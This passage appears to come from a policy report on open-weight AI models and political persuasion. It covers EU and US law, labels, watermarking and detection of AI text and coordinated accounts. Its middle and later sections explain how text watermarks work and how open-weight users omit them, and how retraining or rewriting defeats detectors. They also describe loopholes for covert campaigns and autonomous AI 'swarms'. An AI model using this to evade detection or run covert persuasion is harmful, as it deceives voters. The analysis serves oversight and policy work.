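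A developer loses this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists harmful manipulation among the four risks they must always consider. This is why OpenAI's newer framework includes the category. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but must still obey the Act.

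| Rule | Applies since | Effect on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulative systems | February 2025 | Apply to anyone who provides or uses such a system |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Copyright policy and training summary only, if the exemption applies |
| Duties for models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Apply in full |
| The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Covers whichever duties the developer has |

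All four rules apply as of December 2026, but developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and the far larger Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, so it still has time to comply, even for the larger model. The Act also classes as high-risk those systems intended to influence how people vote. The duties for these systems were originally set to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

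### Why computing-power thresholds miss small models

The computing power needed to train a language model is roughly

*operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text*,

counting only the parameters that the model uses for each token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so it took about 7 × 10²³ operations, one-fourteenth of the EU's threshold. The formula also shows how much text a model would need to reach the threshold.

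| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training text needed to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 208 trillion tokens |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 62 trillion tokens |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion tokens |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 4 trillion tokens |

Llama 3.1 405B, also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, is well over the threshold. This is somewhat reassuring, because that model could match GPT-4o without a reward model. A small model would have to be trained on an enormous amount of text to cross the threshold.

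Training a small model to persuade adds almost nothing to the total computing power used to train it. Training Llama 3.1 8B once on 56,283 persuasive conversations of 3,000 tokens each would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what Meta used to train the original model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original computing power to do so. Choosing among 12 or 20 drafts uses extra computing power only when the model is running, so it does not count towards a training threshold.

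Lowering the threshold enough to cover Llama 3.1 8B would also cover many harmless models of similar size, including those made by universities and start-ups. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it looks for abilities or an impact comparable to those of the most advanced models. A small model that was good at persuasion and mediocre at everything else would probably not qualify. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its definition of catastrophic risk does not include political manipulation.

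### Export controls

According to Lawfare, the United States first applied export controls to an AI model, rather than to the chips used to train it, in June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download.

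The order worked quickly because Anthropic hosted the models. A publisher of weights cannot shut off copies that others have downloaded, and an export ban on a file that is already public would have little practical effect. If such a ban covered future models, the publisher would have to check who was downloading them, which Just Security argues would destroy open access. The ban would also do little about domestic misuse, because an American campaign trying to deceive American voters could still get the model.

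Controls on chips are easier to enforce because chips are physical and scarce. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule could slow the training of large new Chinese models, including open-weight ones, but it would not affect a small model that already runs on a laptop.

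### The American dispute over open weights

In July 2026 American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions, and that the Commerce Department had earlier considered putting Chinese AI companies on a list that would have required American firms to get a licence to use their models. One complaint was distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. The White House accused Moonshot of using it to copy Anthropic's work.

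The industry answered with Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August. The letter argues that open weights increase competition, give customers control of their data and let more people find and fix faults. It accepts that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace, but says that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'.

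This argument is weaker for political persuasion. A security team can use a model to find and fix a hole in its own software before an attacker gets in. Giving voters the same persuasive model does not protect them from a bot that poses as their neighbour. Access to the model does help rival campaigns and researchers, so the letter's point partly holds.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the letter and that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to decline to sign. But Anthropic also opposes a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because those who misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. That is true of a covert operator, but less so of a political consultancy. Amodei wants compulsory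 tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends). These tests would not cover persuasion, and Amodei welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models altogether, so a small persuasive model would escape them too.

Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies that keep their weights secret would benefit from closer scrutiny of open models, and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, sees a danger that large companies will use safety rules to keep out competitors. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and many of the other signatories host or build on them. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they do not show which side is right.

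The case for restrictions on Chinese models rests mostly on security and economic dependence. In a joint November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared them to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American networks bought because it was cheap and then spent years removing. The report found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. The administration has discussed making companies disclose it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. If a model had a hidden political slant, disclosure could help investigators identify the products that contained it, but someone running fake accounts from a private machine would not disclose their use.

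Other proposals would produce more open-weight models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) suggests giving leading AI companies the "safe harbour" they want from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet performance and safety standards. A bill in Congress would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

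These plans could introduce tests that publishers of weights do not currently have to run, and the government could include persuasion among them. The plans would also give anyone who wanted to manipulate voters access to better models. The benefits to competition and research may justify that risk, especially as Chinese developers would publish good models anyway. But if the safety standard left out persuasion, there would be no warning that one of the scheduled releases was much more persuasive than anything already public.

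### Whether weights are protected speech

A US law requiring a licence to publish weights could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because people can't learn what a developer thinks by reading billions of numbers, but researchers do study weights, and publishing them lets others check and build on the work. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. The Supreme Court required such protections in older film censorship cases, including a prompt decision and quick access to a judge.

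The reason for the restriction could matter as much as the status of the weights. If the government restricted a model because it helped people break into power stations, it could argue that it was regulating what the model does, regardless of the ideas it expresses. Restricting a model because it wins political arguments would be much harder to justify. Changing people's minds about politics is a central purpose of the speech that the First Amendment protects, and courts are usually suspicious of laws that restrict speech because it might persuade people. A restriction based on deception would be easier to defend, but the weights alone do not show whether a user will deceive anyone.

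## Rules on political messages, personal data and delivery

Laws on political messages, personal data and delivery apply whichever model wrote the text, so publishing a model's weights does not directly weaken them. They work fairly well on campaigns that identify themselves but much less well on senders who hide, because most of these laws depend on knowing who sent or paid for a message. For covert senders, they only partly make up for not having a company that hosts the model.

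### What the EU counts as political advertising

The most ambitious of these laws is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It defines political advertising as preparing, placing or spreading a message by any means, normally for payment, in-house or as part of an advertising campaign. The message must come from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or be "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a law. The definition excludes ordinary journalism and opinions that people express in a personal capacity.

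A chatbot that argues for a candidate easily fits this definition, but which rules apply depends on who runs it. If a Dutch party hires a company to message voters, the company is providing a political advertising service, and the rules on labels, records and foreign sponsors apply. If the party's own staff download a model and send the messages themselves, this counts as in-house activity under the regulation's preamble, and only the rules on targeting apply. The preamble also exempts electronic messages and phone calls from the transparency rules when no political advertising service is involved.

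A downloaded model can therefore help a party avoid the labelling rules by making a contractor less necessary. A hosted model would probably help just as much, because the regulation excludes "purely ancillary" services and gives computer services as an example.

### Consent, sensitive data and labels

Under the regulation, a sender may use personal data to target online political adverts only if it collected the data directly from the person and that person explicitly consented to its use specifically for political advertising. This rules out data bought from a broker. A party may write to its members, former members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, as long as it does not use their data to decide who gets which message. Nobody may target people they know to be at least a year below voting age.

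Even with consent, a sender may not profile people using sensitive data, which in EU law includes political opinions, religion, ethnicity and health. Under the preamble, this ban also covers guesses about these traits, whether or not they are correct. Lee and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to guess people's party affiliation from their Reddit posts. A campaign that used such guesses to choose who saw its online adverts would break the rule, even if the posts were already public.

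These rules restrict choosing which advert to show to whom, the kind of targeting with the best evidence that it works, but they don't cover persuasive messages that are the same for everyone.

The targeting rules are harder to apply to a conversation. The regulation defines targeting as using personal data to address an advert only to certain people, or to exclude them. A chatbot that asks a voter about rent control and chooses its next argument based on her answer arguably does this with every reply, and her answer reveals a political opinion. A strict reading of the ban would stop a political chatbot from responding to what people tell it, while a loose reading would not cover anything the model learns during the chat. It is also unclear whether an ordinary phone text counts as "online" advertising, the only kind the targeting rules cover. *Challenges of implementation of the regulation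 on political advertising* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that data-protection authorities were still preparing guidelines on targeting this spring.

Where the transparency rules apply, each advert must carry a label that identifies it as political and names its sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. A linked notice shows the amount spent and whether the money came from inside the EU. The sender must disclose whether it used AI to target or deliver the advert, but need not disclose whether AI wrote it. (The EU's AI Act separately requires chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine.) The largest platforms must also add online adverts to a public archive immediately, and other publishers must do so within 72 hours. The adverts must stay there for seven years after they last ran.

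### Foreign sponsors and penalties

In the three months before a vote, companies may sell political advertising services only to EU citizens, non-EU residents who can vote in that election, and EU organisations that no one from outside the EU ultimately controls. But sponsors declare their own eligibility, and the seller must challenge a declaration only if it is "manifestly erroneous", meaning the mistake is apparent from the advert, the sponsor's identity or the context. A company registered in Vienna could easily buy advertising by lying about its Russian owner.

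Fines for breaking the rules on labels, records and sponsors can reach 6 per cent of the offender's annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. The maximum would be €1.2 million for a party with a budget of €20 million, but only €600 for a front company with an income of €10,000. Breaches of the targeting rules fall under data-protection law, where a fine can reach €20 million even for a small organisation. Bressanelli and Bernardi point out that the regulation sets no minimum fine, so companies might choose to base themselves in a lenient country.

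### What happened after October 2025

Meta and Google, the largest sellers of online adverts, stopped running political adverts in the EU before the regulation took full effect. Meta stopped on 6 October, and its *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) blames "unworkable requirements", especially the limits on targeting. Google complained that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale. Bressanelli and Bernardi note that others doubt this, given Google's resources.

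Google also removed seven years of European political adverts from its public archive before the official replacement was ready. The European Commission adopted technical rules for the replacement on 9 April 2026 and was still building it afterwards. So far, a law meant to make political advertising more transparent has left researchers with less information about online adverts than they had before.

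Campaigns' own disclosures have not filled the gap. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025) examined 65 campaigns on a Dutch transparency website during that autumn's national election. Only 43 reported which media they had used. The three largest campaigns that did not report this had spent over €3.2 million between them.

Hungary's election in April 2026 tested the platforms' bans. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes a Facebook page, Kutyakalandok, that ran 121 paid adverts for five AI-generated videos over 50 days. Meta classified all of them as political and removed adverts one by one, but in 96 per cent of observed cases the operators republished the same material by the next day. Another page, created overnight, continued a campaign that Meta had just removed. Meta could recognise the adverts but apparently did not act against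 whoever was behind them. Google removed none of the 15 adverts that researchers reported to it.

*To Ban or not to Ban*, Arning's article for the campaign group Liberties, reports that NEM, a pro-government activist group, launched 183 political adverts worth at least €200,000 on Meta's platforms after the ban. Meta classified 84 per cent of them as political, often after many voters had seen them, and never classified the remaining 29 or so. NEM was openly active in Hungarian politics, so the failure in its case was in enforcing the ban rather than identifying the sender.

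Hungary's government had also done little to enforce the regulation. Its justice ministry confirmed in January 2026, in a response obtained by Liberties, that the government had neither named an authority to enforce the rules nor set any penalties. Ireland had done both, but politicians' adverts were still appearing on Meta's platforms there in September, according to The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026).

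Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* argues that the withdrawal also helped the far right in Germany. Political actors there spent about €14 million on online adverts in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD spent only 2.75 per cent of that, roughly €385,000, and the Greens spent about ten times as much. The AfD therefore lost little when the adverts stopped, and it could still reach its large social media following without them.

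That is plausible, but spending shares cannot show how many votes moved. The AfD was also already leading polls in Saxony-Anhalt, the state whose election prompted the argument, before the adverts stopped. Dachwitz (2026), in the German article *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, gives a more mixed account of the same region. Campaigns there seem to have become more varied without adverts, but platforms' algorithms matter more and reward populism. In Hungary the ruling party spent the most on adverts, and EDMO's *The Houdini ads* predicted that losing them would hurt it most. The effect probably depends on who used to buy the most adverts and who can do without them.

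The rules may soon change. In November 2026 the European Commission held a meeting with interested groups, announced in *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026), to review early experience and make compliance easier. It also began consulting on new election guidelines for the largest platforms, focused on generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026). Those guidelines come under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections from unpaid posts as well as adverts.

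### American rules on calls and texts

The United States has no equivalent of the EU regulation. Its main federal law on automated messages is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers need a person's consent before they call a mobile phone with an "automatic telephone dialing system" or an artificial or prerecorded voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones, treats a text as a call. The consent rule applies to political campaigns, but the national do-not-call list does not. Each unlawful call can cost the caller $500, or $1,500 if it was deliberate.

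US limits on automatic dialling systems seldom apply to AI text conversations with voters. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that such a system must use a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns text people on a list, so their software usually falls outside the definition, even if the conversation that follows is fully automated.

A campaign can use a model to argue with a voter by text without consent, but it needs consent before using the model to read the same words aloud in a call to the voter's mobile. The consent requirement applies because the FCC ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the Act. The month before, thousands of voters in New Hampshire had received a call imitating Joe Biden's voice and urging them not to vote in the state's primary. The FCC later fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million. The consent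 requirement is not entirely secure, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act.

Election law adds little for texts. A political committee must put a "paid for by" notice on many adverts, and on an email if it sends more than 500 "substantially similar" copies. The similarity test is hard to apply when a model writes every message afresh. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules for AI. It said its existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate's campaign applies whatever the technology. That ban does not cover a bot that poses as a neighbour rather than a campaign.

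Mobile carriers have stricter rules than the government. They generally block bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers unless the sender has registered, and political senders usually have to prove their identity. These rules are probably the most useful American control on the AI texting that CBS News describes. A hidden sender can try to avoid them by using many consumer SIM cards or an internet messaging app.

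### State laws, court rulings and federal override

By late 2025, more than half of US states had laws on AI in political messages. Most either ban fake images, audio or video of candidates near an election or require labels on them. These laws would not usually apply to persuasive text generated by a model.

California's bot law, in force since 2019, comes closer. It forbids using a bot to communicate with someone online to influence their vote, if the user intends to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity and knowingly deceives them about the content of the message. Users who clearly disclose that it is a bot are not liable. The law defines "online" as public-facing websites and apps, so it probably does not cover phone texts.

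| Rule | AI text to a mobile | Call in an AI voice to a mobile | AI account on a social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consent rule | Rarely applies, because campaigns text from lists | Applies | Does not apply |
| Most state laws on political deepfakes | Apply only if the text includes fake media | May apply if the voice imitates a candidate | Apply only if posts include fake media |
| California's bot law | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply | Applies to deceptive bots |
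| Carriers' registration rules | Apply to bulk texts from ordinary numbers | Do not apply | Do not apply |

Courts have been sceptical of broader state laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive AI content about elections. One required large platforms to remove or label such content, and the judge found that this conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. The other restricted its distribution, which the judge found violated the First Amendment. The case began with a parody video of Kamala Harris, and the judge had earlier noted that the label California required would have filled the whole screen.

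The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill would have banned enforcement of them for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and asking the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so any override depends on Congress, a court or a valid federal regulation. If a weak national standard replaced laws like California's, any controls it left out would be missing for both hosted and downloaded models.

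### Data brokers and platforms' own rules

American campaigns can get much of the personal data that EU law would stop them from using to target online adverts. States supply lists of registered voters, and companies add details such as estimated income or likely party. About 20 states have general privacy laws, but most do not class political opinions as sensitive data. California's law covers businesses, so it usually does not apply to campaign committees.

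California lets residents tell all registered data brokers to delete their data with a single request, and brokers have had to act on these requests since August 2026. Information from public government records, such as voter lists, is exempt. A 2024 federal law bars brokers from supplying Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control.

These limits work best on data that senders have to buy. Senders can still use a model to infer people's politics from their posts, but those guesses are often wrong, so the limits make targeting less accurate.

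Platforms set their own limits on political targeting. In 2019 Google restricted the targeting of election adverts worldwide to age, gender and general location, and Twitter banned paid political promotion, as *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) recounts. Outside the EU, Meta still requires political advertisers to prove who they are and where they live, and publishes their adverts and spending. The identity checks give investigators a name to start from. But platforms can drop their rules at any time, as Twitter, now X, did when it lifted its ban in 2023.

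The targeting that such rules prevent was less common than many people assume. AlgoSoc reports that, across more than 113 elections, the median share of advertising budgets spent on adverts with three or more targeting criteria was 7.06 per cent. Most adverts used one criterion, typically location. They may still have been effective, because targeting by a single characteristic was enough to persuade people in Tappin and colleagues' study, although choosing a city is much cruder than their method.

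### Three senders with the same model

Suppose three senders each use their own copy of the same open-weight model to try to influence a mayoral election. A registered campaign messages voters in its candidate's name. Some local landlords run 40 fake accounts that pose as tenants and argue against a candidate who favours rent control. A contractor for a foreign intelligence service does the same, and also buys adverts through a front company.

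| Rule | Registered campaign | Anonymous landlords | Foreign contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU consent and profiling rules | Regulators can inspect its records | Apply if the landlords target people, but regulators must find them first | The same, and the records are abroad |
| EU labels and archive | Cover paid adverts and contractors, but not its own messages | Do not cover unpaid posts | Cover the adverts, but the label may name the front company |
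| EU limit on foreign sponsors | Met | Irrelevant | A false declaration may get round it |
| US carrier registration | Identifies the campaign | Irrelevant unless they send bulk texts | Irrelevant unless it sends bulk texts |
| California's bot law | Met with a short disclosure | May be broken, but the state must find them | The same |
| US ban on foreign election spending | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Broken, but the real payer is hidden |

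It hardly matters that no host sees a registered campaign's conversations with voters, because the campaign's name is on the messages, its opponents will read them, and a regulator knows where its office is. Voters can report a false claim with a screenshot. The regulator would lose an independent record of what the model told everyone else, but it could require the campaign to keep its own record.

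The EU's transparency rules do not cover the landlords' posts, even if everyone knows who wrote them, because the landlords pay nobody to publish them. The targeting rules might apply, and the platform can ban fake accounts. But if each account has its own phone number and connection, the platform may not link them, and a court needs a name before it can impose a penalty. A company hosting the model could have seen one customer writing in 40 voices. The landlords have no contractor, advertising account or bulk-texting registration, so without a host, investigators lose a larger share of the evidence against them than against either of the others.

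The foreign contractor leaves more traces because it has to pay for adverts and maintain a company. An investigator can follow the payments without the model's logs. But those traces may lead only to the front company, and the people who gave the orders are outside the court's reach. A host's logs might reveal what those people intended, as OpenAI's did for the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but probably not if the host were in the contractor's own country.

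### Burdens on lawful campaigners and limits on speech

Critics object that such rules burden honest campaigners while dishonest ones ignore them. The EU's experience partly supports this, since Kutyakalandok kept advertising in Hungary while campaigns that followed the platforms' bans stopped. AlgoSoc argues that losing adverts also hurts parties for pensioners or animal rights, and local candidates who need to reach only one town. Charities worry that a definition covering any message designed to influence a law will include their ordinary advocacy.

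Much of this burden came from Meta and Google choosing to leave, which the regulation did not require. Who Targets Me thinks the companies might have stayed if the EU had required only transparency and checks on advertisers, without limiting targeting. That fits Meta's complaint better than Google's, since a law limited to transparency would still have to define political advertising. Who Targets Me doubts that the companies would return if the EU amended the rules.

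Some rules also burden campaigns much more than others. A chatbot can disclose in one sentence that it is automated and which campaign it works for. Getting explicit consent before using a voter's data is much harder, and may be impossible for a new candidate without a list of supporters. A government worried mainly about deception could start by requiring disclosure, though this would leave voters' privacy less protected.

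American courts also distinguish between regulating how a message arrives and regulating what it says. In 2020 the Supreme Court rejected political consultants' request to strike down the whole federal ban on automated calls to mobiles. It removed only an exception for calls collecting government debts, because the exception favoured that speech over political speech. In *Citizens United* (2010), the court struck down limits on companies' election spending but upheld the requirement to disclose who paid for an advert. These rulings suggest that consent rules for AI calls and sponsor labels on paid adverts can survive. Duties on publishers are more doubtful, since a federal appeals court in 2019 blocked Maryland from making news websites publish details of the political adverts they ran.

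Anonymous speech has stronger protection. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman who handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A real tenant who feared eviction would have the same reason to stay anonymous, and a law that forced every account to show a legal name would expose her along with the landlords. A law that required only that automated accounts be labelled would let her stay anonymous, but the landlords would break it, and someone would still have to recognise that their 40 supposed tenants were bots.

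## Labels, detection and preparing the audience

Labelling a message as AI-written has done little to reduce its effect on people's opinions, but telling them that the AI is trying to persuade them has cut the effect by about half. Detectors are very accurate on long AI-written texts and much less reliable on short posts. Platforms can also look for accounts that act together, whichever model they use, although an inconspicuous campaign can look much like a group of ordinary users. These defences can reveal some of the activity that a model's host would have seen, mostly when the sender is conspicuous or careless.

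### Labels that name the author and labels that name the aim

The best-known test of AI labels on political text is by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that effect by 0.11 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.73 to 1.96.

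Of the people who saw one of the two labels, 92 per cent believed it, but labelling didn't protect them from being persuaded. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people had strong views on, and the word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI. A survey of earlier research, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people's ratings of a message are a poor guide to whether it changes their minds.

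*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a plainer label in conversation, just before the EU began requiring chatbots to be disclosed. Each of the 1,500 British participants discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot given Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to argue with facts. One group saw no label. Another saw the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, which position it would argue for, and that it had been told to hide its aim.

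| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98 per cent of every group, including the one without a label, said so afterwards. A label would be more informative on a bot that poses as a neighbour, but even there it might not help much, since Zhongren Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it posed as a human or said it was an AI.

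Labels work better on pictures than on written arguments. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labeling an AI-made image reduced belief in its implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, but an argument about rents is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. Labels can also backfire. The Debrief reports a study in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

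Disclosing the aim protects people better, but it depends on the sender's honesty. After reading the disclosure, participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more willing to see it punished. An open campaign that followed a disclosure rule would lose about half of its chatbot's effect and some goodwill. A covert operator with a private model would avoid both losses by ignoring the rule.

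### How a text watermark works

If senders will not label their text, the software that generates it could add a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers cannot see but a computer can find. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to do this.

1. Before the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word), the software uses the previous token and a rule to divide the whole vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
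2. It makes every green token slightly more likely.
3. To check a text later, someone who knows the rule rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens.

Suppose a model has written "The mayor has" and is equally likely to continue with "promised" or "pledged". If only "promised" is green after "has", the software makes "promised" more likely. One green word proves nothing, but the words in an unmarked text will not consistently be green by chance.

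If a share *g* of the vocabulary is green, and a text of *T* tokens contains *G* green ones, the test is

*z = (G − g × T) / √(T × g × (1 − g))*,

which measures how far the count lies above what chance would produce. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' examples, a quarter of the vocabulary was green and the text had 36 tokens. An unmarked text should contain about 9 green tokens, and this one had 28, so *z* was about 7.3. They suggest treating anything above 4 as watermarked, a level that unmarked text would reach about three times in 100,000.

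Watermarks are harder to detect in short posts. If half the vocabulary is green and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 80 per cent, a text needs about 44 tokens to reach a *z* of 4 on average. If the watermark raises the share only to 60 per cent, the text needs about 400 tokens, far more than most social media posts contain. The watermark is also weaker where the wording leaves little choice. For example, "Barack" is nearly always followed by "Obama", whether or not "Obama" is green.

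Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. In this method and similar ones, the software that picks each token adds the mark, and anyone running a downloaded model controls that software. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran the same Qwen model with and without a watermark to compare the two. Other methods train the pattern into the weights, but further training could probably weaken it, and models published without it will remain available.

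Watermarks are more useful on hosted models. Anthropic says that its Claude models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind. In a published test of one of these models from outside the company, Desyatirikov found no watermark in any of ten initial set-ups, and a redesigned test was inconclusive. A social network would therefore need the host's own detection tool to check for the watermark reliably. Even with that tool, finding no watermark would not show that a person wrote the text.

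### Detecting AI text without a watermark

Detectors can also look for stylistic habits that AI models share. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model given a simple prompt, each caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by humans, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

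The documents included essays, stories and news articles, though, and averaged 751 words. Few political comments are that long. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tested detection on posts that models wrote in the style of X, about subjects such as abortion and Brexit. GPTZero, another commercial detector, had an accuracy of about 82 to 97 per cent when ordinary versions of GPT-4o and Llama wrote from a description of a topic. When the models had further training on human posts, its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. Human readers did little better, at 54 per cent.

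Retrained versions of GPT-4o were as hard to detect as retrained versions of Llama, so this weakness is not confined to open-weight models. The host of GPT-4o could still add a watermark or close the user's account. Detectors have improved since 2025, but Desai and colleagues' results on long documents do not show whether the new ones can recognise a short post by a retrained model.

Rewriting also defeats detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on academic abstracts and found that Pangram missed 19 per cent of the AI versions and GPTZero missed 44 per cent. Each missed at least 96 per cent after a further rewrite to make the text seem human.

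False alarms matter more when bots write few of the posts. Suppose covert bots write 1,000 of a million posts, and a detector catches 900 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would wrongly flag 9,990 posts, or about 11 for every bot post it caught. With the 0.01 per cent error rate that Desai and colleagues measured, it would wrongly flag only about 100. The lower rate may not hold outside tests. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its detectors to wrongly flag 1 per cent of human text in standard collections, and found higher error rates on real web pages.

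Even a perfect detector of AI text could not tell whether the text was manipulative. Many people use a model to write in a second language or tidy up a complaint to their councillor, and a social network that removed all AI text would remove their writing too.

### Finding accounts that act together

Platforms can instead look for accounts that behave as if one person runs them. Such accounts may share a server or a phone, post at the same time, link to the same pages or promote each other. As with CopyCop's websites, these traces do not depend on which model wrote the text.

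AI weakens the public signs of coordination because every account can say the same thing in different words. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much this matters by adding fictional campaigns to real messages from 195 public Telegram channels, many of them about the wars in Gaza and Iran. Because they created the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find.

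Methods that look for copied text, shared links or simultaneous posting each worked only when a campaign left that trace. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. It found every campaign that pushed its message often, even when half the channels wrote in English and half in Russian. But it struggled with quiet campaigns that made vague claims, where at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

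If a platform made the detector more sensitive and removed the accounts it flagged, it would silence some political communities much more than others. To catch 80 per cent of the channels in one quiet campaign, the detector would also have flagged about 17 per cent of genuine channels. It would have wrongly flagged 27 per cent of the channels aligned with Iran, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain. The errors probably occur because certain outlets relay the same sources and so resemble one another.

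These detectors used only public messages. A platform can also check phone numbers, devices and connections, so it should do better than outside researchers. It has some chance of catching the landlords with 40 fake tenants, but small, quiet groups like theirs are the hardest to find.

### Proposals for coordinated AI agents

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect such groups to become larger and more independent. They define a "swarm" as a set of AI-run accounts that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision. Their paper, which *Science* published in 2026, proposes several defences.

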